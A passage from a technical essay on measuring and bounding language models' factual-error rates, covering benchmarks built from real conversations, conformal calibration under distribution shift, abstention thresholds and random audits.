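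People who accept WildChat's offer of free access in exchange for publication of their conversations may not be typical users. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) finds that practical guidance makes up 14.7% of the Australian conversations in WildChat, compared with 28.8% of ChatGPT use worldwide. Self-expression, which includes small talk and role play, makes up 16.7% of the Australian conversations. But these users also live in one country and wrote their messages earlier, so the gap in practical guidance can't be attributed to the way WildChat recruited them.

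A post on OpenAI's alignment blog tests WildChat more directly, by using its conversations to predict how often GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 show undesirable behaviour in real use. The predictions are off by a factor of roughly three on average. The post describes this accuracy as useful for evaluation, and it probably is for finding problems, but it is too coarse for promising an error rate. If predictions of factual errors were equally inaccurate, an error rate of 5% on WildChat could correspond to under 2% or as much as 15% in real use.

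### Advice, editing and supplied documents

A training plan has no reference answer, so a method that labels whole answers can't use it for calibration. Claim filtering can, because the plan contains claims that are true or false. But claim filtering has mostly been calibrated on biographies, answers to search queries and solutions to maths problems. The truth of a claim in a biography doesn't depend on the reader, whereas "You can start running again two weeks after this sprain" may be right for one person and wrong for another. Whoever labels that claim has to know the medical history in the conversation.

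Removing claims from advice can also do harm without breaking the guarantee. Suppose a model's reply about a painkiller includes the dose and a warning about alcohol, but the warning appears in only half of the sampled replies because the others mention different risks. A filter based on claim frequency might keep the dose and remove the warning. The reply would still count as fully correct because every remaining claim is true, even though it is more dangerous without the warning.

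In writing tasks, it is often unclear whether a claim should be attributed to the model or the user. Chatterji and colleagues found that in about two-thirds of writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they had supplied. If a user's letter gives the wrong founding date for a company and the model corrects only the grammar, the labelling rule has to specify whether that counts as a model error. If it does, the operator would learn little about the model's knowledge from that label, and a filter that deleted the sentence would annoy a user who had asked for a proofread.

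When a user supplies a document and asks about it, the answer is judged against that document. *FECT* (2025) tests this with claims that language models derived from contact-centre conversations, each labelled by whether the transcript supports it. If the customer is mistaken, a summary can be faithful to the transcript but false, so faithfulness and truth need separate labels and targets. A threshold calibrated on trivia is based on neither the transcript nor the model's reading of it.

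### Follow-up questions

Chatterji and colleagues illustrate why their classifier needed context with a user who writes only "10 more". The message makes sense only after the earlier request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. For an abstaining system, the question is the whole conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies. Two users who type the same words may be asking different questions, and a new model changes the questions as well as the answers, because a model's replies become part of later questions.

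Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, studied hallucination in simulated conversations. They prepared 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had a language model play the user and write two follow-ups to each. Outside programming, the tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a judge with web access counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it.

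In the domains with citations, hallucinations became more common in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because the follow-ups narrowed a broad request to a specific fix. An error rate measured on opening questions would therefore be too low for later turns in some subjects and too high in others.

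Abstention changes the later turns of a conversation. If a system withholds its first answer, or removes some claims from it, the user's next message responds to a different text. Transcripts from a model that never abstains are therefore a poor match for conversations with the same model under an abstention rule, even if the users and opening questions are identical.

### False premises, recent events and search

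A question can rest on a false assumption, such as why Norway left the European Union, which it never joined. The right reply corrects the assumption, but the model's sampled answers might all offer a reason instead. If most of them gave fishing rights as the reason, a rule based on agreement would accept that answer. A calibration set in which every question has a straightforward answer includes no such cases.

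Fan and colleagues ran a related experiment with 350 short questions. Some were about real but obscure items, such as artworks in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others used the same wording for items that did not exist. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to answer wrongly about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about obscure items because the training data contains just enough about them. Questions about things that don't exist may therefore be less of a problem than questions about things that hardly anyone has written about. The experiment didn't cover false assumptions about well-known subjects, like the one about Norway.

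Requests for information in the ChatGPT data include questions about current events, which many benchmarks exclude by design. SimpleQA, for example, requires reference answers that do not change over time. This keeps its labels valid, but a threshold calibrated on it does not reflect errors caused by outdated information.

A search tool can supply newer information and works well on short questions. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search. On their own harder questions, search reduced the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. On legal questions, however, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% with search. Most of the remaining errors involved real sources that did not support the claim. On questions about research papers, Opus with search cited missing or incorrect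 references for only 7.0% of claims, but 29.5% of its claims lacked support in the source.

Search also affects scores based on agreement between sampled answers. If the model retrieves the same page for all ten samples, the answers will tend to repeat what that page contains, whether or not it is right. Their agreement then depends partly on the search engine's ranking, which can change from day to day even if the model stays the same.

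### Factuality tests built from conversations

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) aims to measure errors on material closer to real use. The researchers extracted 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from the English conversations in WildChat, and asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each one. The names come from users, but every prompt uses the same template, written by the researchers. Wikipedia had no page for 52% of the names.

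Web pages supported between 75% and 93% of the claims, depending on the model. These models are now old, but the pattern is still informative for anyone who calibrates on biographies. GPT-3.5's claims about people were supported 80% of the time, compared with 92% for places. A threshold calibrated on people would therefore be too strict for places, if the claims were otherwise alike. But models hallucinated more about things without a Wikipedia page, and everyone in FActScore has one. These two differences have opposite effects on the error rate, and an operator would need labels from real use to tell which was larger.

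Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of supported claims, 93.4%, partly because it declined to describe more than a quarter of the names. When every claim in the paragraph had to be right and abstentions counted as failures, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 came first.

Ren and colleagues took 400 real user conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with two questions and two replies, and had people label all 800 replies. They found a hallucination in 251 (31.4%), but their definition includes replies that don't address the request. For example, when a user asked how to make amphetamines, the model's description of the drug counted as a hallucination because it answered a different question. Just under 20% of the 800 replies (157) conflicted with known facts. The models date from 2023, so today's rates may be much lower.

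The labels also suggest that errors in the same conversation are related. If errors in the two replies of a conversation were independent, about 39 conversations would have had a hallucination in both. The published totals imply that 88 did. Some topics are harder than others, which would be enough to produce this clustering, and follow-ups to a bad answer may add to it. Either way, 800 replies from 400 conversations carry less information than 800 replies from separate ones. Calibrating on them as if they were separate could reduce coverage for the same reason as in the earlier example of several questions from one person.

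| Test | Models | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, well-documented topics | GPT-5 family, no search | False claims | About 1% |
| SimpleQA, short questions | GPT-5-thinking with search | Questions without a correct answer | 4.9% |
| WildHallucinations | 15 models from 2023–24 | Claims without support | 7–25% |
| Real LMSYS-Chat-1M messages | Models from 2023 | Replies with a hallucination | 31% |
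| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | Mostly claims that the cited source does not support | 30% |

These rates measure different things and can't be ranked. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, and their test counts a true claim with the wrong citation as an error. Still, the GPT-5 family is at both ends of the range, with a rate of around 1% on LongFact and, for GPT-5-thinking without search, 65% on HalluHard. A model's low error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used and what counted as an error.

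### Questions that never reach the calibration set

Researchers usually remove hard-to-label questions before calibration. *FECT* excluded claims that its annotators found inherently ambiguous, and its agreement score reached 0.82 after the exclusion. Zhao and colleagues removed names with several meanings and names for which no usable web page remained. Both decisions make sense for a benchmark, which needs reliable labels, but they leave the calibration data without the cases in which a user is least able to check the answer.

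The effect of discarded questions on the overall error rate can be bounded. Suppose labellers discard 15% of questions, and the system answers 10% of the rest wrongly. Those errors make up 8.5% of all questions, so the overall error rate is between 8.5%, if the system answers none of the discarded questions wrongly, and 23.5%, if it answers all of them wrongly. The calibration data can't narrow this range, because the discarded questions have no labels. An operator can get a single number by requiring a label for every discarded question, but that number then depends on essentially arbitrary judgments for 15% of the data.

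Ren and colleagues show that keeping the difficult cases makes labelling harder. Three annotators labelled half of the conversations with only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.591), and a lead annotator settled their disagreements. One person labelled the other half alone.

Even in that dataset, most of the selection happened before labelling. The filters kept English conversations with exactly two exchanges and removed those with toxic content, redacted names, or very short or very long queries, which left about 48,000 of the million conversations. Ren and colleagues then dropped the groups that mainly involved stories or code, leaving about 25,600, and chose the 400 from near the centres of the remaining groups. These are real messages, but they are the most typical ones from less than 3% of the collection. Unusual questions, on which a model may be most likely to guess, had little chance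 of selection.

### Asking again after an abstention

Users of a deployed system also select which questions it receives. Someone who gets "I don't know" may rephrase the question and try again. Suppose the model cannot answer a question correctly, and each attempt independently produces a confident wrong answer with probability 10% and an abstention otherwise. A user who tries up to three times will get a wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

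The error rate per message is still 10%. On average, such a user sends 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 messages and gets 0.271 wrong answers. An operator who counts messages and a user who counts questions would report very different error rates for the same conversations.

Rephrasing also raises the rate of wrong answers per message when questions differ. Suppose 100 people each have one question. The system answers 50 correctly on the first try, and the other 50 are of the kind just described. If nobody tries again, five of the 100 messages get a wrong answer. If everyone who gets an abstention rephrases, for up to three tries in total, the system receives about 186 messages and gives 13.6 wrong answers, a rate of 7.3%. The rate rises without any change to the model or threshold because users send more of the questions on which the system abstains.

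Independence is a strong assumption here because the same model receives every version of the question, and its gaps in knowledge don't depend on the wording. If rephrasing never changed the outcome, the probability of getting at least one wrong answer would stay at 10% however often the user tried. If each attempt produced wrong answers on a different tenth of such questions, that probability would reach 30% after three attempts. A user might also add a guess when rephrasing ("Wasn't it 1802?"). If the samples then tended to repeat the guess, it would pass a threshold based on agreement more easily.

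### What developers publish

In a supplement to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports accuracy and a hallucination rate on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers.

Later figures come from prompts that resemble real conversations. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 used thousands of such prompts, and an AI model with web search graded the responses. The reported share of incorrect claims was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively. GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than its predecessor on both measures. These numbers are second-hand, but they illustrate how much the definition of a target matters, because GPT-5.2 Thinking would easily meet a 5% limit on incorrect claims but miss a 5% limit on responses with a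 major error.

Some announcements give only relative changes in error rates. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Halving an error rate can mean going from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The flagged conversations are also biased toward errors that users noticed, so they leave out false claims that nobody doubts, where abstention would be most useful.

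Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview separate errors about the world from errors about the input, and also cover false premises and pressure to give in to the user, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Separate results are more useful to an operator than a single average because the mix of cases differs between products.

A test drawn from production traffic can still be a poor calibration set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests based on challenging conversations from real use, including cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". These tests concern harmful content, but the same reasoning applies to factual errors. A threshold calibrated on difficult cases would probably make a system abstain far too often on ordinary questions, although such cases are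 good for comparing two models.

All of these figures are averages over prompts that the developer chose, so they provide much less assurance than a conformal guarantee for its customers' questions would.

### Services with a fixed stock of questions

Calibration works much better when the questions come from a known list. Suppose a company has 50,000 old contracts and wants a model to extract the expiry date from each. It draws 999 at random, has people label them, sets a threshold, and runs the same model with the same settings on the other 49,001. The random draw makes the contracts exchangeable, so the guarantee holds by construction. The contracts don't change, nobody rephrases the question, and each answer can be checked against its contract. The company only has to keep illegible contracts in the sample and decide in advance how to count them.

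A quiz app that draws its questions from a large written collection can calibrate on a random part of that collection, and the guarantee then covers the rest. A public trivia dataset might be a reasonable substitute for that random part if it resembles the collection.

Public benchmarks are also useful for services that they don't resemble. An operator can use TriviaQA to choose the score, the prompt and the number of samples without using up its own labelled questions. The only harm from poor choices is extra abstention, provided the threshold is set using suitable data.

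A university admissions desk falls in between. Its applicants ask about a limited range of subjects, and one handbook contains most of the answers, so staff could label several hundred past questions in a few days. Deadlines and fees change, but usually on dates the university knows in advance. Last year's questions would be far better calibration data for this desk than any public benchmark. They would still include few questions about a course that opens this year, although next year's applicants are likely to ask about it.

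## Methods for a mismatch between calibration and use

The admissions desk's calibration questions will never quite match its live ones, because last year's applicants did not ask about a course that opens this year. An operator can reweight the calibration questions, set a separate threshold for each kind of question, decline to answer unfamiliar questions, or adjust the threshold after learning which answers were wrong. Each method replaces exchangeability with another condition, and some need far more information from live use than others.

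| Method | What it needs from live use | What must hold in place of full exchangeability |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | The mix of questions, or a batch of unlabelled ones | Each kind of question has the same right answers as before and appears in the calibration set |
| Thresholds by group | The group of each new question | Questions are exchangeable within each group |
| Screening | The model's uncertainty about each new question | Questions that would break the guarantee make the model uncertain |
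| Adaptive conformal inference | A prompt verdict on every answer | The verdicts are right |
| Recertification | A labelled batch from each new kind of traffic | Later questions resemble the batch |
| Random audit | Labels for a random sample of answers | The sample is random and the labels are right |

### Weighting the calibration questions

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, weights each calibration question by the probability of such a question in use divided by its probability in calibration. Suppose the calibration set has 80 easy and 20 hard questions, while 40% of questions in use are easy and 60% are hard. Each easy question gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each hard one gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The easy questions then have a total weight of 40 and the hard ones 60, which matches the mix in use.

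The ranking includes the new question with its own weight and a score of infinity, because its real score is unknown. With 100 unweighted calibration questions and α = 0.1, at most nine scores can lie above the threshold. For a new hard question with weight 3, the total weight is 103, and the calibration scores above the threshold can have a combined weight of at most 10.3 − 3 = 7.3. This allows 14 easy questions above the threshold, or two hard ones and two easy ones. Hard questions therefore influence the threshold far out of proportion to their number.

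Weighting also lets an operator estimate the error rate before deploying the system. In the earlier example, where this change of mix raised the error rate from 10% to 22%, weighting the errors in the calibration set gives 22%, so the operator can raise the threshold before deployment.

Weighting makes the threshold less precise because the threshold then relies on fewer examples. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each calibration question. Here it is 100²/200 = 50, so the 100 weighted questions fix the threshold roughly as precisely as 50 unweighted ones would. If only one of the 100 questions were hard, its weight would be 60 and the effective sample size would fall below 3. A new hard question would then have 60/160, or 37.5%, of the total weight. That exceeds α, so the threshold would be infinite and the system would abstain on every hard question.

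The coverage guarantee holds in full with the correct weights if the right answer to a given question has the same distribution in calibration and in use. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that these weights depend on question probabilities that nobody can estimate reliably for text.

### Estimating the weights from text

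Lin and colleagues estimate the weights from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Their method, DS-CP, needs labelled calibration questions and a batch of unlabelled questions from use. It works as follows:

1. Convert every question in both collections to an embedding.
2. Train a classifier to tell which collection a question came from.
3. Turn the classifier's probability p that a calibration question came from use into a weight, p/(1 − p), adjusted for the sizes of the collections.
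4. Give the new question the largest weight of any calibration question, instead of its own.
5. Compute one weighted threshold for the whole batch.

If the collections are equally large, a calibration question to which the classifier assigns a 75% probability of coming from use gets a weight of 3, and one at 33% gets 0.5. Without the fourth step, a question unlike anything in the calibration set could have so large a weight that every prediction set would contain every answer. This step avoids most of these useless sets, but the full guarantee no longer applies. Lin and colleagues prove instead that coverage is at least 1 − α minus a sum of total variation distances between scores, and an operator can't measure these distances without labels from use.

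The tests of DS-CP used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and 16 open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are now old. Calibration used one of 17 subjects and testing used another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with a coverage target of 90%. For every model, standard conformal prediction fell well below 90% on some pairs, and for several models it missed the target on more than half of them. DS-CP raised the median coverage of every model and made severe shortfalls in coverage rarer, but its prediction sets were modestly larger and some pairs stayed below 90%.

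Lin and colleagues argue that DS-CP does more than enlarge all sets, because coverage rose most where standard conformal prediction had done worst. However, any higher threshold would tend to produce this pattern, since coverage that is already 97% can't rise much. DS-CP also produces larger sets as the effective sample size shrinks. At an effective sample size of 50, it gives the new question between 2% and 12% of the total weight, and this alone raises the threshold. The main comparison was with standard conformal prediction, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the weights and how much from this increase in the threshold.

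The embeddings may also fail to separate questions the model can answer correctly from those it can't. A question about a famous cup final and one about a regional league's cup final could have similar embeddings even if the model can answer only the first correctly. A classifier would then give them similar weights, and the weights would largely fail to correct for a shift toward obscure matches.

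### Where weights cannot help

Weighting cannot correct an outdated label. Suppose questions about Estonian tax are five times as common in use as in calibration, and the calibration labels predate the rise in value-added tax from 22% to 24%. Weighting then counts each answer of "22%" as five correct answers. The estimated error rate may fall, although these answers are now wrong.

Weighting also fails for kinds of question that the calibration set lacks, because the formula would divide by zero. If 5% of applicants ask about the new course, an operator can weight last year's questions to match the other 95%. If the error rate on those is 10%, the overall rate could be from 9.5% to 14.5%, depending on how often the system is wrong about the new course. The only remedy is to write and label some questions about that course.

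### Guarantees for groups of questions

Weighting requires the operator to know the mix of questions in use. If the error rate is at most 10% on easy questions and at most 10% on hard ones, it is at most 10% for every mix of the two, so the operator doesn't need to know the mix. Setting a separate threshold for each group achieves this, but becomes awkward when groups overlap, as when a question is both about medicines and from a patients' forum.

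*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) handles overlapping groups with quantile regression, which predicts the value that a chosen share of outcomes will not exceed, rather than the average that ordinary regression predicts. Here the outcome is the score of an answer's highest-scoring false claim. The method fits the threshold as a function of features of the prompt and the response, such as which groups the prompt belongs to.

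At α = 0.1, the regression penalizes each calibration score by its distance from the fitted threshold, multiplied by 0.9 if the score is above the threshold and 0.1 if it is below. Raising one group's threshold slightly reduces the penalties for scores above it and increases those for scores below, and the two effects balance when about 10% of the group's scores lie above. The regression also includes the new answer, using a trial score because the true one is unknown, much as the n + 1 in the ordinary formula accounts for the new answer. A filtered answer is then free of false claims with probability 1 − α within every group, including groups that overlap. Achieving exactly this probability requires some randomness in the threshold, so the system could filter the same answer differently on two occasions.

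The same result covers other changes in the mix of questions. An appendix by Cherian and colleagues shows that the guarantee still holds when the questions are reweighted in any way that the regression's features can express. If the features are group memberships, the groups can become more or less common in any proportion. If they include a page's popularity, the guarantee also holds under some gradual shifts toward less popular subjects. It does not cover changed answers, or changes within a group that the features don't capture, such as easier or harder questions about the same medicine. Cherian and colleagues list changes in how people use a system over time as a limitation.

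They tested the group guarantee on 8,516 biographies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and grouped the biographies by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The target was at most three false claims in 90% of biographies. They allowed three because the scores separated true claims from false ones so poorly that a stricter rule would have left little text. The error rate varied with popularity when they used a single threshold, as Mohri and Hashimoto do, but stayed close to the target in every group when the threshold depended on popularity. The system kept more claims about frequently viewed people and fewer about obscure ones.

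### Why groups and not single questions

Ideally, a 90% guarantee would hold for every question separately. Cherian and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk and by Barber and colleagues that, without strong assumptions, a method can provide this only with sets too large to be useful.

This is because a rare question almost never appears in the calibration data. Suppose two worlds differ only in the right answer to one such question, which is Paris in the first and Geneva in the second. Their calibration sets will almost always look the same, so the method must treat the question the same way in both. To guarantee 90% coverage in both worlds, its prediction set must include both Paris and Geneva, each with a probability of at least 90%. The same argument applies to any other answer, so the set must nearly always contain any given candidate. An abstaining system with this guarantee would therefore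 have to abstain on nearly everything.

The argument applies only when questions are so varied that each one is practically unique, as questions to an assistant are. It does not apply to a group that makes up a fixed share of the traffic, because a large enough calibration set will contain examples from that group. Extra assumptions, such as that similar questions have similar scores, can also avoid its conclusion, but the guarantee then depends on how well those assumptions hold.

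Small groups come close to the impossible case. A group that makes up 2% of questions has, on average, 20 examples in a random calibration set of 1,000, one more than the minimum for α = 0.05. When a threshold is set from 20 examples, its true coverage is below 90% about one time in eight, although the target is 95%. More than a third of random calibration sets of this size would contain fewer than 19 examples from the group, and a system with a separate threshold for the group would then have to abstain on the whole group.

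Cherian and colleagues could study small groups because a language model labelled their data. Biographies of people whose pages had fewer than 100 views made up 1.5% of the total, or about 88 of the 5,890 used for calibration. An operator who relies on human labels would spend less by collecting extra questions from the rare group than by enlarging the whole calibration set.

### Guarantee levels that vary with the prompt

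Filtering an answer to meet a fixed probability target can remove most of it. When GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a short reply to a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering at the 90% level removed nearly everything. Cherian and colleagues let the guaranteed probability vary with the prompt. For this question, their method lowered the guarantee to 63% and kept almost the whole reply.

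The method first uses separate data to learn which level is likely to keep at least 70% of an answer's claims, then calibrates thresholds for these varying levels. The promised levels are then calibrated, so among answers in a group that the system labels as 70–80% likely to be free of errors, between 70% and 80% are. This works only if the regression's features include the promised level. When Cherian and colleagues left the level out in a simulation, the promised probabilities were right on average but had no relation to the true ones.

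They also trained the claim score. Conditional boosting adjusts how four existing scores are combined so that the filter keeps as many claims as possible while the group guarantee still holds. On medical questions at the 90% level, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. When the level could also vary, the system kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers, with guarantee levels between 50% and 85%. Over 100 random splits, with 2,354 answers for calibration and 500 for testing, these levels matched the measured frequencies.

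These frequencies depend on weak labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged its own claims against reference replies, many of which a language model had written. Physicians wrote the references for only 201 questions. The promised levels are also low for medicine. A patient who reads a reply with a promised level of 63% should expect more than a third of such replies to contain a false claim, and the level doesn't show which claim is false. Reporting the low level is more honest than giving an unqualified answer, but a clinic might reasonably prefer the heavily filtered reply.

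### Turning away unfamiliar questions

An operator can also try to recognise questions that do not belong with the calibration set and abstain on them. *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a significance test on the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy. It computes the usual conformal p-value, using the entropy for each question as the nonconformity score. If two of 99 calibration questions have entropy at least as high as the new question's, the p-value is 3/100. This is below a significance level of 5%, so the system declines to answer.

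A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question only if the prediction set for that question, calibrated on the others, contains the right answer. This lowers the p-values, so the system declines more often. The test in the first version needs no labels, and neither version needs labels for the questions asked in use.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues calibrated Llama 3.1 8B on psychology questions from MMLU-Pro and tested it on 13 other subjects. They set the target miss rate at 28% because, on the worst subject, the model's samples did not include a right answer for about 27% of questions. Without screening, the prediction sets missed the right answer on 83% of maths questions, compared with 15% of the maths questions that passed the screen. With SConU-Pro, the miss rate did not exceed the target in any subject.

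If both figures refer to the same prediction sets, only 17% of all maths questions had a set containing the right answer. For these to make up 85% of the questions that passed the screen, at most 20% can have passed, so the screen must have rejected at least 80% of maths questions. Rejecting that many is probably right for a model that was calibrated on psychology and is weak at maths, but the improvement comes from abstaining, not from better answers. Many of the misses were also harmless to a system that abstains when the prediction set is empty, because the psychology threshold often left it empty.

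The screen detects only high uncertainty, so it misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. Passing it therefore doesn't show that a question is exchangeable with the calibration set. The usual proof also doesn't apply to the questions that pass, because the screen filters the new questions but not the calibration set.

### When a shift detector goes off

Other detectors compare a whole batch of recent inputs with older ones. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) tested whether such detectors predict how much coverage a system will lose. The models were gradient-boosted decision trees, not language models, and performed eight classification tasks on supply-chain records. Lee trained them on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on later records.

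All eight tasks went through the same disruption, but the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Three standard detectors reported a shift on every task, and their readings had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss. With tens of thousands of records in each test set, a detector can pick up differences far too small to matter. Lee also set the threshold for one detector at 0.002, although the conventional threshold is 0.1.

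The loss of coverage depended more on how each model used its inputs. Coverage tended to collapse when one input dominated the predictions, and the rank correlation between this dominance and the loss was 0.83. Measuring dominance worked much less well for small neural networks, so it is unlikely to work for language models. The detectors' failure is more likely to carry over, because questions can change without changing the scores that determine coverage. An alarm is a good reason to label some recent questions, but its strength doesn't reliably indicate how much coverage has been lost.

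### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

If the operator learns soon after each answer whether it was right, the system can correct itself. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, keeps a working error level αₜ and updates it after every question:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the system made an error and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the working level by 0.009, which makes the system more cautious, and each question without an error raises it by 0.001. Nine questions without errors therefore offset one error, so the level is stable when the system errs on one question in ten.

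The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the questions. Summing the updates over T questions shows that the average error rate exceeds the target by exactly (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT), where α₁ is the starting level and αₜ₊₁ here is the level after the last question. If the working level reaches zero, the system abstains on everything and can't make an error, so the level never falls below −γ. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, the excess is at most 11/T, or 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 questions, even if the right answers change or someone chooses the questions to cause errors.

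However, the average can hide bad periods. A system could give many wrong answers for a week and then abstain long enough to bring the average back to 10%. Lee also found that restoring coverage can make prediction sets too large to be useful. On the three supply-chain tasks with the largest losses, adaptive conformal inference recovered between 47.5 and 71.8 points of coverage, but on the task with 459 classes, the prediction sets then contained 74–89% of the classes.

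For an assistant, getting verdicts on its answers is the harder problem. An abstaining system needs a verdict on every answer it gives, and few users check. If users report half of the wrong answers and the system counts unreported answers as correct, its reported error rate will settle at 10% while its true error rate is 20%. The method suits tasks where the correct answers become known anyway, such as extracting dates that a clerk later confirms against the document.

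### Models that keep training

Further training changes a model's scores even on the same questions, so an old threshold may no longer fit. In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) study models that learn one subject after another and may forget earlier ones. They keep a small store of labelled questions from every subject and use it to calibrate the latest version of the model. The reference answers can be reused, but the new version has to answer the stored questions again.

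The live questions have no subject labels, so the method has to estimate their mix. It assigns each question to the subject whose average embedding is closest, then uses the stored questions to correct for mistakes. Suppose it assigns 90% of the stored science questions to science, along with 20% of the stored history questions. If it then assigns 480 of 1,000 live questions to science, the true number of science questions, s, should satisfy 0.9s + 0.2(1,000 − s) = 480, which gives s = 400. The method reweights or resamples the stored questions to match the estimated mix.

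The correction is reliable only if the subjects are easy to tell apart. In this example, chance variation in the assignments gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 16 questions. If the method assigned 55% of science questions and 45% of history questions to science, the standard deviation would be about 160, and the estimate would be nearly useless.

Zhou and Cheng's formula for the weights is also incomplete. It weights each stored question by its subject's estimated share of the live questions, which is right only if the store holds equally many questions from each subject. If the store holds 80 easy and 20 hard questions and the live mix is 40% easy and 60% hard, each easy question gets a weight of 0.4 and each hard question 0.6, so the hard questions have 27% of the total weight instead of 60%. Dividing each weight by the subject's share of the store fixes this.

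The method also lets the system refuse outright when its samples disagree widely, or add "can't answer" to the prediction set in doubtful cases. It needs no feedback on live answers, but it assumes that questions within each subject are exchangeable. A new subject, or harder questions within an old one, would break that assumption and might not change the estimated mix of subjects.

### Certifying a new threshold for each kind of traffic

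*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas for decision models, which are language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as where to route a customer's message. It uses a score to predict whether each decision is wrong. A statistical test on labelled data determines the score threshold for answering, so that the error rate among answered inputs meets a target with 90% confidence. Each known kind of input has its own threshold. Inputs that don't resemble any known kind, and all inputs after an alarm, get the strictest threshold available.

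When a new kind of traffic appears, the system waits for a labelled batch. In the experiments, the batch had 560 items: 300 to retrain the model, 100 to decide whether to keep the retrained version and 160 to certify a new threshold. The certified threshold is valid for later inputs if they are exchangeable with those 160. Even with no errors, the test requires 45 answered items for a 5% target and 230 for a 1% target, so 160 items are too few to certify 1%.

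Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no guarantee before any labels arrive. They measured how often it exceeded a 10% target on nine kinds of unfamiliar input, with three training runs each. The table gives the results for two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba.

| Rule for answering | Qwen3-0.6B: tests above 10% (of 27) | Qwen3-0.6B: inputs answered | Qwen3-4B: tests above 10% (of 27) | Qwen3-4B: inputs answered |
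|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction set with a single option | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
| SHIFT-JEV | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |
| Strictest SHIFT-JEV threshold for every input | 3 | 32.8% | 2 | 52.7% |

The prediction sets were bound to do badly by this measure because they control coverage, not the error rate among answered inputs. The part of SHIFT-JEV meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs contributed almost nothing. Applying the strictest threshold to every input worked better, though Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after looking at the results and say it needs confirmation. At a 5% target, SHIFT-JEV stayed within the limit in every test, but only because it abstained on nearly every input.

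On two of the unfamiliar tasks, no threshold could have helped the smaller model much, because 30–60% of its decisions were wrong even among the 5% in which it was most confident. A system like this needs labels from the new traffic or a better model. The results also concern tasks with a short list of options, which free-text answers don't have. With such a list, the system can count how often it predicts each option and detect a change.

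### Labelled random audits

An operator who can obtain a few hundred labels can measure the error rate directly with a random audit, in which someone checks a random sample of the answers the system has given to users. The audit requires only random selection and correct labels. The questions need not resemble the calibration set, and the threshold can come from any method, including guesswork.

If the auditors find no errors in 300 answers, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound that certified thresholds use. With three errors, the observed rate is 1% and the bound is about 2.6%. These figures apply to the error rate among answered questions. To bound the error rate over all questions, the operator samples from all questions and counts abstentions as correct.

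The bound applies only to the period and system the sample came from. An audit of September's answers can't account for a new model, a changed tax rate or a new group of users in October. An operator therefore has to repeat the audit, and each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. Weekly audits could produce two or three bounds a year that are too low, so reporting only the best of several audits is a mistake.

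A clean audit also reveals little about rare kinds of question. If 2% of the answers concern medicines, a sample of 300 contains about six of them. Even if all six are correct, the upper bound on the error rate for medicines is 39%. An operator who worries about medicines should draw a separate sample of 300 answers about them.

Mistakes by the auditors matter more than mistakes made during calibration, because no later step catches them. If auditors catch only two-thirds of wrong answers, a sample of 300 answers in which they find none wrong supports an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.5% instead of 1%. Since wrong answers cluster within conversations, a sample should include at most one answer per conversation.

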